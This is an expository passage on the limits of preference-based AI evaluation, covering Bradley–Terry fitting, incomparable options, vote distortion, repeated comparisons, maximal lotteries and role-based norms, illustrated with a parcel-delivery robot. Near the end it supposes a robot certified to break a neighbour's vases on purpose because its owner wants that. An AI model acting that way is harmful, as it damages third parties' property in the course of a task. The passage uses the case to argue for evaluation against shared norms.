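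Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't resolve a cycle in a person's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when choices don't follow the model, the fit gives the closest choice probabilities the model allows, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The ranking can therefore depend on how often the tester asks about each pair. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If the tester asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If the tester asks about A and B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B third, which contradicts the person's usual choice in two of the three pairs.

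A tester can look for cycles by including some pairs from opposite ends of the list, then show the person any answers that conflict. The owner in the example may decide they were wrong to ignore the extra risk at each step, and say how many seconds a one-point risk is worth. If they stand by all five answers, the tester has no ordering of those routes to check the robot against.

### Options that can't be ranked

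A person may also have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. If this person found the options equally good, a slight improvement to one should make them prefer it, as it should for a model that is indifferent between a car and $3,000. But many people who find neither option better would still have no preference if they would earn slightly more in the new country, so they didn't find the original options equally good.

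Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted that neither option is better than, worse than or equal to the other, but argued that they can still be compared through a fourth relation, which she called being "on a par". Sceptics reply that one option may be better without the person knowing which, or that "better" has no sharp boundary. The tester has much the same problem in each case, because the person has no answer to give.

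A forced choice records an answer even when the person can't rank the options. Suppose the person picks at random between staying and moving, whether or not moving comes with the raise, but nearly always picks moving with the raise over moving without it. The next table compares these choices with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair.

| Comparison | Person's choices | Fitted model |
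|---|---|---|
| Moving with the raise over moving without it | 95% | 79% |
| Moving with the raise over staying | 50% | 66% |
| Staying over moving without the raise | 50% | 66% |

The model places the option of staying exactly halfway between the two versions of moving, which wrongly implies that a small raise could settle whether political freedom is worth the risk of poverty. Collecting only one answer per pair would be worse, because the answer key would contain whichever option the person happened to pick, and an agent that picked the other would fail.

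The tester can detect these gaps by repeating a close comparison with one option slightly improved. If the person still can't choose, the pair doesn't belong in the answer key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest scoring each option separately on several values, such as freedom and security. One option then counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Under this rule, moving with the raise is better than moving without it, but neither is better than staying.

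With the parcel robot, the tester could use a range of weights. Suppose the owner gives a delivery 10 points but can only say that a broken vase loses between 4 and 7. Delivering the parcel and breaking one vase is then worth between 3 and 6 points, which beats doing nothing at every weight in the range, so the tester can keep that question. With two broken vases, the value is between −4 and 2, so the tester should drop the question. If the robot faces that choice, it should ask the owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think a good assistant would help someone make a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better.

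They also accept that people can usually weigh their values against one another in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Most deliveries are probably settings of this kind. A model that advises people about careers or emigration will encounter far more pairs that those people can't rank.

### When a strong minority loses the vote

An agent may have to serve many people. Suppose the residents of a building vote on two delivery routines, A and B. Each resident assigns each routine a value between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10.

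| Residents | Share | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 80% | 0.1 | 73% |
| Strongly prefer B | 20% | −0.9 | 0.01% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | −0.1 | 58% |

B is better on average, but A gets about 58% of the votes. The strong preference for B is nine times as large as the mild preference for A, but it can't shift nine times as many votes because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. A's share is 23 points above an even split in the group with the mild preference, and can be at most 50 points below in the group with the strong one.

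A vote of 58% would also result if every resident preferred A by 0.034. A would then be better on average, whereas B is better on average in the other building. If each resident votes only once, the tester can't tell the two buildings apart, no matter how many residents vote.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this missing information can matter. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the average value of the best option divided by the average value of what the method picks, in the worst case. They prove that with one comparison per person and a large number of options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

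(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses an example with one good option among many poor ones. Suppose 16.5% of people value the good option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 83.5% value the good option at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The good option is worth 0.165 on average and each of the others about 0.033, a ratio of 4.9. But with these numbers, the good option wins only half its comparisons. The others also tie with one another, so every pair splits evenly and no method can do better than guess which option is good. Making 0.04 smaller, and adjusting the group sizes to match, brings the ratio up to 5.

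The usual training method for language models can produce more distortion than this minimum. If nothing limits how far training moves the model, the model learns to favour the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons, as under what voting theorists call the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues show that for large β this rule's distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. If developers limit how far the model moves, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases, and the distortion for a real population may be far lower.

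### How often must each person answer?

Asking each resident twice is enough to tell the two buildings apart. A resident's two answers agree 51% of the time in the building where everyone mildly prefers A, and 69% in the divided building, because the minority there nearly always picks B.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats it takes to rank options by their average value. Each repeat has to come from the same person, about the same two options and the same task. They prove that the number needed grows in proportion to

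log(1/Δ),

where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two options. Making Δ ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, and no method can improve on this rate of growth.

The obvious method is much worse. It estimates each person's gap from how often they pick each option, restricts the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages across people. For someone whose true gap is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so averaging doesn't remove the bias. The number of repeats needed to make this bias small enough grows with 1/Δ².

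One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods depends on how many times in a row a person gives the same answer before switching. A run of L identical answers counts as a gap of

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) / β,

and this is correct on average if the run can go on for as long as it needs to. Some people would almost never switch, so the method stops at a random point and gives later answers extra weight to make up for the runs that it cut short. The average number of repeats per person then doesn't grow as Δ shrinks. In one set of simulations it stayed between 1 and 2.24.

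These averages don't mean that two answers from each resident are enough to find the better routine. If the tester in the divided building stopped every run at a fixed length and didn't use the extra weights, B would come out ahead only at lengths of 31 or more. The random method avoids asking everyone so many questions, but the number of people the tester has to question grows in proportion to 1/Δ² as Δ shrinks.

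Existing data rarely include the same person judging the same pair more than once. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If researchers collect new data with repeated comparisons, anyone who remembers their first answer and sticks to it will appear to have a very strong preference.

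The method also assumes that everyone has the same β. If the 20% who always pick B are just more careful voters, their consistency doesn't show that they care more. Averaging also requires 0.9 to mean the same thing on each person's scale, and votes can't establish that. The tester could ask residents directly how much is at stake for them, or report the two groups separately and let the residents decide.

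### Lotteries instead of rankings

A group's choices can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking, as Condorcet showed. One way to choose among the options without forcing them into a single order is a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability of being chosen. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, define it using the margin Mᵢⱼ, the share of comparisons that option i wins against option j minus the share that it loses. The probabilities p must satisfy

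Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every option j.

An option drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed alternative. Such a lottery always exists, and a computer can find one by linear programming.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 80% to 20%, the lottery gives each option a one-third chance. Against A, drawing A ties, drawing B usually loses and drawing C usually wins, so the average win rate is half. If one option beats every other, the lottery gives it all the probability, whereas a fitted Bradley–Terry ranking doesn't always put it first. Adding copies of an option doesn't help it, because the copies share the probability it already had.

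Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest possible distortion with one comparison per person, so their distortion is at most about 5 when β is 10. This limits the loss but doesn't recover the missing information. In the vote between two delivery routines, the lottery would choose A every time, because A won 58% of the votes.

Small changes in who votes can also change the lottery a lot. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. All the margins are 0.6. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% are, models 1 and 3 get just under half each.

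Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in whichever group is worst served. They divided votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, while the robust one split the probability among four models and had a higher win rate in its worst-served group. The designer still has to decide which groups count, and dividing voters by language doesn't help a minority spread across all four groups.

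A lottery is more useful for identifying a group of good options than as an answer key. Residents may not want a robot to decide at random each morning whether to risk breaking a vase. But a tester could accept any option with a positive probability in the lottery, and fail an agent only for choosing something else.

### Preferences or norms?

Suppose the vases belong to a neighbour whom the parcel robot's owner dislikes, and the owner assigns a weight of +1 to each broken vase. The owner sees everything, answers consistently and shares the robot with nobody. A tester could recover that weight exactly and then certify a robot that goes out of its way to break the neighbour's vases.

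Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment, partly because people build them from reasons and values that a choice alone doesn't show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career before their relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Preferences also change, sometimes because a person has adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an agent that serves someone's current preferences may manipulate later ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the answers in a dataset stay as they were when developers collected them. A dataset of comparisons therefore doesn't keep up with changing preferences by itself.

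Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the norms of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, respects the values behind a request as well as the request itself, and may refuse to help someone harm others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to a tutor, which should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and to a mediator, which should be fair and impartial. *Position* (2026) calls for a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accepts that this would rule out a vast number of preferences that people really have.

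The most persuasive point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make is that people who compare a language model's answers for training usually already judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would like for themselves. A rater can mark an answer as worse because it is harmful, even if they enjoyed reading it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that these comparisons are evidence about a standard, and that the standard is the real target.

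Someone still has to decide what the norms are and whether an agent meets them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should settle disputed norms. They hope that formal theories could help machines reason about norms, but accept that people would have to check those theories against human judgements too. Agreement on a norm doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. The residents of a building could almost unanimously adopt a rule that their robot serves an unpopular tenant last. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can encode exclusion or harm, and that social science can clarify a norm without showing whether it should govern a system.

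Written norms also leave hard cases to judgement, as the outside judges' split verdicts on some changes in the office benchmark showed.

Comparisons are therefore still useful under role-based norms, but the tester has to ask the owner, the neighbour and the other residents which run is more acceptable from a delivery robot in their building, instead of asking only the owner which run they prefer. The neighbour's answers would probably expose the +1 at once. The residents could still miss a vase hidden in a cupboard, contradict themselves about small risks, or disagree about how long a parcel can wait.
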